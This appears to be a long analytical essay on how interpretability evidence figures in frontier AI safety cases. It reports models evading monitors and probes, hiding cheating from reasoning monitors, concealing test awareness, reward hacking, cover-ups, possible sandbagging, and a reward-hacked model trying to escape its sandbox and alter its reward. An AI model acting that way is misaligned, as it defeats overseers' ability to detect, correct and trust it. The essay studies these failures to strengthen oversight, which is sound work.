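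An experiment with a monitor that reads training transcripts suggests that a detector can quickly become less reliable under repeated attempts to evade it. Anthropic took examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With a single attempt, detection fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still rated every kind of cheating as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the examples as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against the monitor. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Anthropic's activation-based tools.

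The company should therefore log each time a detector's results led to a change in training, and keep at least one detector that nobody has used to guide training. A more direct test is to plant an objective in a copy of the model, put the copy through the same later training, and see whether the reserved detector still finds the objective.

### The model knows it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It mainly threatens the behavioural part of a safety case. Interpretability is most useful to the case in addressing this threat, because researchers can use it to check whether good test results depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested.

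The best-known example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's researchers repeated some of their tests of misaligned behaviour while suppressing internal directions connected with being in a test, and the measured rate of misalignment reportedly rose from 0% to 8%. Without the second result, the first would have looked like good evidence that the model was safe.

The increase does not by itself mean that the model was hiding a bad objective. Steering the model in an unrelated control direction might have produced some of the same misbehaviour. The model may also have used its suspicion as a legitimate clue, for instance by recognising a contrived invitation to blackmail and declining it. But on either explanation, the original 0% was a poor guide to what the model would do in a situation that seemed real.

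Internal readings of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, as in the blackmail test described earlier. A monitor that read only what the model wrote in that test would have recorded no awareness. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 openly reasoned about tests roughly as often as its predecessor did, but counting open remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model is suspicious.

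Anthropic ran most of the important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. It also made the tests more realistic by using its own staff's instructions and tools and discarding messages that looked artificial. It concluded that test awareness was under control for a model of that ability but would remain a significant challenge.

The results for Mythos Preview were more reassuring about hidden objectives. Suppressing test awareness increased help with misuse, as mentioned earlier, but otherwise had limited effects, including on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. A hidden objective would be more likely to appear in those three behaviors than in help with misuse. However, Anthropic did not suppress test awareness in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

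The company also has to show that suppressing these directions would expose a model that was behaving well only for tests. It could train a model to misbehave only when it believes the situation is real, then check whether suppression makes it misbehave in a test. Researchers should try directions from several sources, along with unrelated control directions. If suppression exposes the model trained to misbehave and does not change how the company's own model behaves, the defeater is much weaker. Monitoring real use can provide the remaining evidence, though staff rarely put a model in the extreme situations that tests can create.

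OpenAI proposes that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If developers measured recognition only from written reasoning, a model could stay below the level by leaving its suspicions out of that reasoning, so the rule would work better with measurements of the model's internals.

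### How much weight internal evidence carries in practice

Developers give internal evidence a modest role in their documents. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying the model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people either. Anthropic relies more on the model's training, its resemblance to earlier models, its behaviour and its limited ability to hide things. When researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a side task without attracting attention, it succeeded only 18% of the time.

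The case would therefore survive without the interpretability work, but some parts of it have little backup. Anthropic lists the routes by which a model might contribute to a catastrophe and rates its protection against each. In one, the model quietly does poor work across a lot of safety research. Anthropic rates its monitoring for this as weak and relies mainly on its belief that the model has no inclination to do it. A hidden objective that escaped the audit could do some of the most damage here, and the researcher in the hypothetical fears something similar.

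Several of the other supports were weaker for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave less weight to the model's resemblance to earlier ones because its abilities had improved more than usual. The model was also slightly better at concealment. In tests where it wrote out long reasoning, it completed secret side tasks undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Despite this, when Anthropic sets out its background expectations, it says only that the "limited amount" of work on internal evidence from recent models gives further reassurance.

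Google DeepMind published a different kind of case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not try to show that the model had good goals, only that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Let $H$ be severe harm from scheming, $S$ stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ basic *situational awareness*, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to plan around them. The case then has the form

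$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

The logic is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) question both premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Against the premise that severe harm requires great stealth, they cite two accidents. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. These accidents show that one change from a trusted source can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a misaligned model with the same access would not need to stay hidden for long.

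The other premise rested on behavioural tests. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The reviewers also saw a gap between the tests, which measured behaviour on specific tasks, and the claim that the model itself had no dangerous abilities. They believe that behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody can see are not enough for such a serious decision. Interpretability could provide further evidence, but an internal tool would face Nanda's objections.

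OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 concerns training runs rather than finished models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of ability. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

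| Document | Main support | Weight of internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 4.6 | Training history, behaviour and limited ability to hide | Modest: a check for broadly active goals and for test awareness |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Monitored use, audits and training data | Modest: extra reassurance and a check on behavioural tests |
| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | None in the evidence that the reviewers weighed |
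| OpenAI's training guidelines | Better training tasks, containment and monitoring | None mentioned in The Indian Express' summary |

### What older industries expect of a safety case

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI developers tend to start theirs once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because test planes didn't crash. If AI developers drop that part of the method, they can't cite its record in aviation or nuclear power as a reason to trust their own safety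 cases.

The criticism applies to some documents more than others. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview covers how staff checked training tasks for rewards that might encourage cheating or power-seeking, and OpenAI wants documentation before a training run may continue. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully carried out. But the DeepMind reviewers found basic items missing, including a definition of severe harm and a description of how staff would use and oversee the model. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment.

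A company may also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call *paper safety*. Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer that they concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would object to a document that a team assembled in the last week before a launch. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems now write some safety cases, which can read coherently even if nobody at the company understands the argument.

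Interpretability evidence is especially easy to misuse in this way, because few readers can tell a thorough search from a superficial one. In an older-style safety case, the researcher would have entered her feature as a defeater on the day she noticed it. The company could not have finished the case until someone answered the defeater, or estimated the remaining risk and explained why it was acceptable. An outside team could then have checked the answer. The review of DeepMind's case took six people one day a week for three months. Full time, it would have taken them just under three weeks, so the researcher's company would have to hand over its evidence almost immediately to keep its launch date.

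## Evidence of danger compared with evidence of safety

A team can establish that a model is dangerous by confirming one misaligned objective, so even interpretability tools that miss many objectives can support an argument for a halt. To establish that the model is safe, the team has to rule out every harmful objective in every context where people will use it. A safety case therefore depends partly on the tools finding nothing, but they cannot rule out the objectives they miss.

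### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Suppose 10% of models like the researcher's are misaligned, and a tool flags half of the misaligned ones and 1% of the aligned ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models.

| Result | Misaligned models | Sound models | Chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Silence | 50 | 891 | 5% |

An alarm raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 10% to about 85%, but silence lowers it only to about 5%. If the team had several tools with these error rates and independent errors, two alarms would make misalignment almost certain. The team would need seven silent tools to bring the estimate below 0.1%.

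Even that is optimistic, because different tools tend to miss the same problems. If none of the tools could detect the objectives of a fifth of the misaligned models, those 20 models would remain among the 900 sound ones however many tools the team tried, and the estimate could never fall below about 2%. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the results depend on that strategy, and further tests cannot reveal more than the strategy does.

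*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

### When silence is the stronger evidence

These numbers depend on the assumed error rates, and other rates would reverse the result. Suppose a tool flags 99% of misaligned models but also half of the aligned ones. If the estimated probability that a model is misaligned starts at 10%, a flag would raise it only to 18%, while the absence of a flag would lower it to 0.2%.

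*International Agreements on AI Safety* attributes to Righetti the view that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Researchers know of no feature that every model with a hidden objective must have, so they cannot build an equivalent test for hidden objectives. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini relied on tests of ability instead.

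Kaur calculates when a clean result outweighs a failure in ordinary behavioural tests. In the example, a developer uses 520 independent prompts to decide whether a model's rate of harmful answers is $p$ or half of $p$. The table shows Kaur's results, converted into the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of the higher rate.

| Higher rate, $p$ | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
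|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

As Kaur emphasises, a clean result is the stronger evidence at 1%, but at this rate one harmful answer also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model should have given about five. A single failure both points to danger and is weaker evidence than a clean result only when $p$ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, a clean result soon becomes almost worthless as evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the riskier hypothesis. An objective active in one context in 10,000 would belong in the bottom row.

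### A finding of danger is a broad claim too

Comparing one confirmed objective with a claim about every objective may seem unfair, because confirming an objective takes most of the work. An alarm comes from particular tasks, so a team that attributes it to a standing objective has to claim that the same goal would steer the model in untested situations. A safety case also generalises from tested situations to untested ones.

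This objection is largely right about the alarms that current tools produce. A tool may rarely flag an honest answer as deceptive but still often flag a harmless episode as a standing objective. If the false-alarm rate for standing objectives were 10% instead of 1%, an alarm would raise the estimate from 10% to only 36%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 6%.

Researchers can show that a model is dangerous without showing that it misbehaves in every situation or identifying its goal. For example, a tendency to sabotage monitoring software under common conditions is enough to refute a broad claim that the model is safe.

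An alarm also gives the team a suspected objective to investigate, while a silence leaves them with no particular place to look. Researchers can design a new test around that objective, which makes it easier to avoid repeating the first test's errors. If the two tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, a second alarm would raise the probability from 36% to about 74%, whereas a second silence would lower it from 6% to only about 3%.

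The developer can narrow the gap by limiting its safety case to certain uses. The difference is then one of degree, but it remains large for a model that the public will use for almost anything.

### Which results people check

A finding of misalignment can be much stronger evidence than a clean result, but it may persuade executives less. They already want to believe a clean result, which lets them keep their launch date. Acting on a finding of misalignment means giving up revenue, so they will ask for replication, control directions and a list of innocent explanations.

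*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) describes people as asking "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones.

In the first experiment, 44 students completed a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in emotionality. They then considered a claim that all the men of one class in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four cards represented one of the men, with his emotionality on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The students saw one side of each card and chose two to turn over to test the claim.

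People usually forget to check the card of the man who died late, although it could disprove the claim. Of the students for whom the claim implied an early death, 46% chose the right two cards, compared with 10% of the others. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". When the stereotype was unflattering and about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% otherwise.

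The students reasoned better about claims they disliked. The executives are therefore right to question evidence of danger closely, and they should question evidence of safety just as closely. However, students solving a puzzle are a weak guide to how executives with a product to sell reason.

A study of real medical results is somewhat closer. Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, analysed data from 590 people in Berlin who had their cholesterol measured twice, six months apart, and rated each result's accuracy from 1 to 7. After the first test, people who received unexpected bad news gave an average rating of 5.2, while the other groups averaged between 5.8 and 6.0. After the second test, people who received good news they had expected trusted it equally whether or not it contradicted their first result. Everyone else trusted the second result less if it contradicted the first.

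An interpretability report that finds no misalignment in a well-behaved model is expected good news, the only kind of news that Renner's participants did not check against their earlier result. But when a bad result repeated an earlier one, participants believed it as readily as good news. Renner attributes this pattern to closer attention rather than wishful thinking, and Dawson and colleagues report that people usually accept unwelcome claims when the evidence is strong. A researcher who finds misalignment may therefore persuade people more by replicating her result than by explaining it better.

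*Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001), however, found in three investigations that people trusted research reporting a health danger more than research reporting little or no danger. They had more confidence in animal tests showing a food additive was harmful than in tests showing it was harmless.

The results may differ because one audience had more to lose than the other. A shopper can easily avoid one additive, but someone with a high cholesterol reading may have to give up favourite foods. If so, members of the public who don't depend on a model might believe a warning about it that the developer's executives doubt. Nobody seems to have tested this with interpretability findings.

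### How NASA judged warnings and reassurance

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any previous launch. Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company changed its position after NASA called the temperature data inconclusive.

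NASA's argument had some merit, because the second-worst leak of its kind had occurred at about the highest launch temperature. But the engineers now had to prove that launching was unsafe, and the company later acknowledged that they could not. The inconclusive data did not show that launching was safe either. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision-making process was flawed.

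In 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. According to a commentary in Today, NASA's engineers assumed without test data that the damage was harmless, and no manager asked them to justify this. NASA accepted this assumption of safety even though it had demanded proof of danger for Challenger. In a later test, foam left a large hole in a simulated wing.

Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster, and managers may have been right to overrule many weak warnings that nobody remembers. Even so, the executives in the hypothetical could easily make both mistakes in one meeting, by rejecting the feature as inconclusive and then citing the lack of findings from the other tools as proof that the model is safe.

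### Results that both sides can cite

A probe that never raises an alarm may mean that the model is honest or that the probe doesn't work. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the probe in the illustration fails on this model by never raising an alarm. The absence of an alarm would then lower the estimate only from 10% to about 7%. An alarm would still raise it to 85%, because a probe that had failed in this way could not have produced one. If the probe could instead fail by raising alarms at random, an alarm would be weaker evidence.

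The developer can settle part of this dispute by running the probe on a *positive control*, a model known to have the property the probe should detect. Kaur says developers routinely build such models for their safety tests but almost never publish how often the tests detect the property in them. Even a published rate could be too high, because a model that recognises tests may be harder to catch than the control.

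A model is harder to judge when it passes testing after an early version behaved alarmingly. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview engaged in cover-ups, but the final version showed no clear cases. Anthropic can cite this change as evidence that its training improved the model, while a critic can argue that the early cover-ups show what that training tends to produce.

Suppose the tool in the illustration flags an early version, which raises the estimated probability of a misaligned objective to 85%, and retraining removes such an objective 60% of the time. If the tool then flags nothing, the estimate is about 21%, four times as high as for a model that was never flagged. If retraining also made the objective harder to detect, and the tool would now catch it only 10% of the time, the estimate would be about 32%. A developer that publishes the clean result without the earlier alarm therefore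 makes its model look much safer than the evidence justifies.

### One standard for both results

Before the search, the developer should publish what it will require of each result, its estimate of the risk, and the level of risk at which it would halt.

| Requirement | If the tool raises an alarm | If the tool is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | False alarms on sound models, including odd but harmless ones | Misses on models with known objectives |
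| Other explanations | Tests of each innocent explanation | Tests for a dead probe, an inactive objective and evasion |
| Replication | A second team repeats the predictions | A second team repeats the search and the positive control |
| Scope | Contexts in which the alarm occurred | Contexts searched |
| While questions remain | The release waits | The release waits |

Publishing a tool's error rates before using it lets everyone work out whether finding no sign of misalignment could justify a release. In this illustration it could not, because the estimated probability of misalignment would still be 5.3%, above the 5% threshold for a halt from the earlier example. If the tool caught 54% of misaligned models instead of 50%, the estimate would fall just below the threshold.

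Stating the estimates in advance also exposes inconsistent reasoning. If $M$ means that the model is misaligned and $A$ that the tool raises an alarm, then

$$P(M)=P(A)\,P(M\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(M\mid\text{not }A).$$

In the illustration, an alarm has a 5.9% chance and would raise the estimated probability of danger to 84.7%, while silence has a 94.1% chance and would lower it to 5.3%. The average weighted by those chances is 5.9% × 84.7% + 94.1% × 5.3%, which equals the original 10%. An executive who would have dismissed any alarm as noise must also leave the estimate at 10% if there is no alarm. A worried researcher cannot treat both an alarm as proof of danger and silence as proof of clever concealment, because the two results cannot both raise the estimate.

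The company also needs people to challenge a result that shows no misalignment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning and recommends opponents who look for gaps, in the hope that the two sides' biases will largely cancel out. The product team will challenge evidence of misalignment because it wants to launch, but evidence of safety may go unchallenged unless the company appoints critics and gives them the same access and time as the people who wrote the safety case.

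The opponents could write a *risk case*, a structured argument that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. That is a good reason not to claim that older industries endorse the method, but a company could still use a risk case to find weaknesses in its own safety argument.

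Replacing the human judges with AI systems would not guarantee equal treatment of evidence of danger and evidence of safety. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' conclusions aligned strongly with their prior beliefs, which may not appear in the record of a decision. It also found suggestive signs of motivated reasoning in some settings. Anthropic already uses Claude to sort flagged transcripts. A developer that does this should mix in known dangerous and known harmless cases and publish the AI judge's error rate for each.

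If the search in the illustration found nothing, the company could say so and add that the tool misses about half of misaligned models and that the estimated risk had fallen from 10% to about 5%. Its marketing department would probably prefer to say that researchers had looked inside the model and found it safe, which would overstate the evidence.

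## Warning others compared with repairing the model

If a researcher finds a feature that indicates misalignment, and it survives every check that sceptics propose, her company can use the finding in two ways. It can show the evidence to regulators, customers and competitors in the hope that they will agree to slow down. Or it can look for the cause and retrain the model, perhaps without telling anyone. Amodei has the first use in mind when he looks to interpretability for definitive proof of danger.

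### A second try before release

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made an early case for repair in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. In his account, the main benefit of interpretability is a *mulligan*, a golf term for a second try at a bad shot. The developer checks what a model has learned before releasing it. If the model has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, the developer discards it and trains another.

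This is a small, private halt, in which the developer has to convince only itself and loses a training run rather than a product that customers already use. But retraining helps only if the training method sometimes produces sound models. Suppose the tools catch half of misaligned models and never flag sound ones, and the developer retrains until a model passes. If 10% of training runs go wrong, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 90% go wrong, about 82% of the models that pass will be misaligned, and the developer will need fewer than two attempts on average to get one. Hubinger's own condition is that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

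Olah also hoped that developers would design models deliberately, knowing why they work, instead of relying on trial and error. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge, they would notice when nobody had done the analysis. If Olah is right, research meant for repair could also change what outsiders demand, because a company that could not explain its model would look careless.

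### Finding a bad goal without knowing how to prevent it

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known objection to the hope that detecting misalignment would prevent disaster. He argues that knowing a moderately powerful system is planning to kill everyone does not tell anyone how to build a more powerful system that isn't. In his example, DeepMind refuses to run the dangerous system, but Facebook's AI lab destroys the world two years later, so he says interpretability would only have let humanity die "with more dignity".

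Yudkowsky's reason is that developers train on behaviour they can observe. He thinks they have no general way to put a chosen goal inside a model or to verify that it is there, so a developer that finds a bad goal can start training again but cannot choose the goal that replaces it.

Yudkowsky is right that finding a problem does not fix it, but a finding can narrow the search for a fix. For example, descriptions of activations helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that an odd habit in a weak model is very different from a goal in a powerful one. Olah's optimism also had limits. According to Hubinger, he expected models' concepts to become clearer until the models reached roughly human ability, and then increasingly alien. Repair therefore depends largely on whether bad goals have causes that developers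 can change, and on whether a correction made in one model still works in a more capable successor.

If repair is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, the warning matters more. Let $r$ be the chance that a repair works and $h$ the chance that enough people heed the warning. If either would prevent the whole loss and the two chances are independent, the finding prevents this share of the expected loss:

$$r+(1-r)h.$$

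Raising $h$ from zero to 50% increases the share only from 90% to 95% when $r$ is 90%, but from 10% to 55% when $r$ is 10%. If nobody heeds the warning, the share is $r$, however good the evidence is. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind heeds the warning but its rival does not, so the warning achieves nothing without coordination between rivals.

### How a repair can weaken a warning

A repair can also reduce the chance that anyone heeds the warning. If the executives hear on Monday that their model weakens monitoring software, and on Friday that the training team has fixed it, they will see little reason to delay the launch. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would heed the warning without a repair, but only a 10% chance after a quick fix. The fix then reduces the expected loss only if

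$$r+0.1(1-r)>0.5,$$

which requires it to have at least a 44% chance of working. A patch with a 30% chance would do more harm than good, because the finding would prevent 37% of the loss instead of 50%. This leaves out the cost of a halt, which would make the repair look better.

A repaired model also no longer shows the fault. Transformer described cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, so an official who examined the final version would probably find none and would have to rely on Anthropic's records.

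Developers can preserve some of this evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to measure the failure and runs them on later models. These tests now cover agents that attack systems outside their assigned task and models that hide from users what stopped them from finishing a job. But the tests record behaviour, so a finding about activations would be lost unless the developer also kept the old weights and the tool used to read the activations.

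### Training against the detector

The two uses conflict most directly when a developer trains a model to stop setting off a detector. Yudkowsky warned that this training produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had already warned of something similar in a passage that Hubinger quotes. They wanted people to give a model feedback on how it reaches an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work, but recognized that the model might learn to look right in the interface used to inspect it and so fool its developers.

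A model can satisfy a probe by becoming honest or by hiding its deception. If deception still helps the model succeed at its task, hiding the deception may earn a higher score than giving it up.

Experiments have shown that training a model against a detector can either correct its behaviour or teach it to hide that behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. The same year, researchers at FAR.AI used a lie detector to help decide which answers a model should learn from. When the detector missed many lies and the model could try out many kinds of answer, the model often learned to evade the detector. With a more accurate detector, or a strong penalty for drifting away from the original model, it became honest.

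In a follow-up experiment published in 2026, FAR.AI used coding tasks on which a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. It trained models against a probe that read the models' activations. Some models learned to add justifications for the cheat, which kept the probe's score low. The models' internal representations also drifted during training, even without a penalty from the probe, so a probe built beforehand could stop working. A large enough penalty, combined with a strong constraint on drift, again produced honest models.

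These results suggest that training against a detector is less hopeless than Yudkowsky's warning implies. But the researchers knew when their models were cheating or lying, so they could tell whether training had made the models honest or taught them to evade the detector. A developer that suspects its model has a naturally arising objective lacks that knowledge. If the detector stops flagging the model, the developer can't tell whether training has repaired the model or removed the only evidence that it needs repair.

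Greenblatt doubts that internal findings will persuade people to take costly action, but he still sees a use for them in repairing models. In a post for Redwood Research, he suggests that researchers could study ways of removing misalignment by iterating, or even training, against a detector, provided it is robust enough. Iterating against a detector differs in degree from optimising against it. A team that uses a detector to choose the best of eight retrained models gives the training process at most three bits of information about the detector, since $\log_2 8=3$. A training run in which the detector passes or fails 100,000 responses could give it up to 100,000 bits. A few attempts at repair therefore give the model much less opportunity to learn to evade the detector, though the team could still choose a model that evades it by luck.

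Researchers can also use a model's internals in training without scoring the model on a detector. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discusses two such methods. One removes the directions for an unwanted concept while the model learns a new task, so it must find a solution that doesn't use the concept. The other, *preventative steering*, adds the unwanted trait during training and removes it before deployment. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights toward it less.

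The team warns that enough training pressure will break any of these methods. It is most hopeful about using modest pressure to tip a model towards one of two solutions that would work about equally well. It also admits that improving the training data is an extremely strong alternative. Internal methods have a better chance with problems that are particularly hard to fix through data, such as a model that behaves well in training but badly in the real world.

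### What a known cause adds to a warning

Repair can also make a warning more convincing. If the researcher can say which training tasks produced the model's habit of weakening monitors, competitors can check whether they use similar tasks.

Anthropic's work on flawed training tasks comes close to this. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company found problems in more than 10% of the reinforcement learning environments it was using when it reviewed them in April. The problems included broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly.

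Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that permitted reward hacking, to see how they would affect its behaviour. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attack internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously. The company concluded that substantial reward hacking in training may teach a model to take long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

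The comparison with the untrained copy makes this a stronger warning than an account of the break-ins alone, and it identifies what developers need to repair. But the 80 environments concentrated a problem that affected about a tenth of normal training. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, but does not establish that they caused the break-ins, and Anthropic does not claim that reward hacking is the only cause of misalignment. The results that ITmedia describes are also behavioural, so they provide little evidence of what an internal finding could add.

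The same is true of the three days of Mythos Preview's training that Anthropic reversed in February. ITmedia confirms the reversal and attributes it to signs of reward hacking, without mentioning any internal evidence. Anthropic's own account, described earlier, cites notes and disclaimers that staff could read. Anthropic was also monitoring features during training, so internal signals may have contributed, but nothing published suggests that they did. The reversal was much like Olah's mulligan, but the warning to others came late, because the account that ITmedia summarises appeared six months afterwards.

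A failed repair can also be a warning. Suppose the researcher's team thinks there is an 80% chance that a few faulty tasks explain the feature, and a 20% chance that the cause is something more general in how the company trains models. Removing the tasks and retraining would eliminate the feature 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. If the feature remains, the probability of a general cause rises from 20% to about 67%. Executives who cannot follow an argument about features will still understand that their engineers tried the obvious fix and it failed.

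Similarly, Anthropic pointed out that earlier system cards had already described the biased reasoning and recklessness it saw in the summer's break-ins. The company had not managed to remove these tendencies, and neither the repair nor the warning had been sufficient by the time the models reached real systems.

### Where the research teams now put their effort

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think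 and generalise.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. Lindsey cites Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the study of the four break-ins, as an example. He wants such investigations to find root causes and support "legible public communication" about them, so the team is working on warnings as well as repairs.

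In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where they could measure progress. The team's companion post describes a hypothetical model that puts a security flaw into critical monitoring code. Researchers would need to find out whether the model was scheming or merely confused. The developer should raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly if the model was scheming, but should reduce the risk without panicking if it was confused.

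This investigation would help both to warn others and to repair the model, and the team says its work is valuable even to people who want AI progress to pause. The team aims to gather enough evidence about one hypothesis in one incident, which it considers more realistic than proving that a whole model is aligned. It concedes that there may be no conclusive evidence if a model schemes while avoiding detection, and that rigorous evidence will not be enough to make people respond properly.

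Much of both agendas concerns behaviour that has already gone wrong, which fits Greenblatt's view of what persuades people. Less of each concerns findings like the researcher's, made in a model that still behaves well, although Anthropic's work on unspoken misalignment could produce more of them. Neither team says how it divides its staff between warning others and repairing the model.

Repair also gives companies a reason to slow down even without proof that a model is misaligned. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that during its six-week delay to pretraining, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It is also improving its training environments and pretraining data, and checking major changes to its algorithms before adoption to see whether they would make models harder to monitor. OpenAI makes smaller decisions of this kind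 during training, tracking signs of misalignment across each reinforcement learning run to help decide whether to continue or change it. Executives may accept a delay more readily when engineers have a list of things to fix than when a researcher can offer only a probability that the model is misaligned.

The team in the hypothetical could ask for a delay on those terms. Before anyone retrains the model, the team should save a copy, give an outside evaluator access to it, and agree with the executives on how many repairs the company will attempt before postponing the launch. If the original feature then stops activating but a detector held out of the repair work still predicts which monitoring programs have gaps, the researcher can show the executives the faulty programs and explain that the repair only appeared to work.
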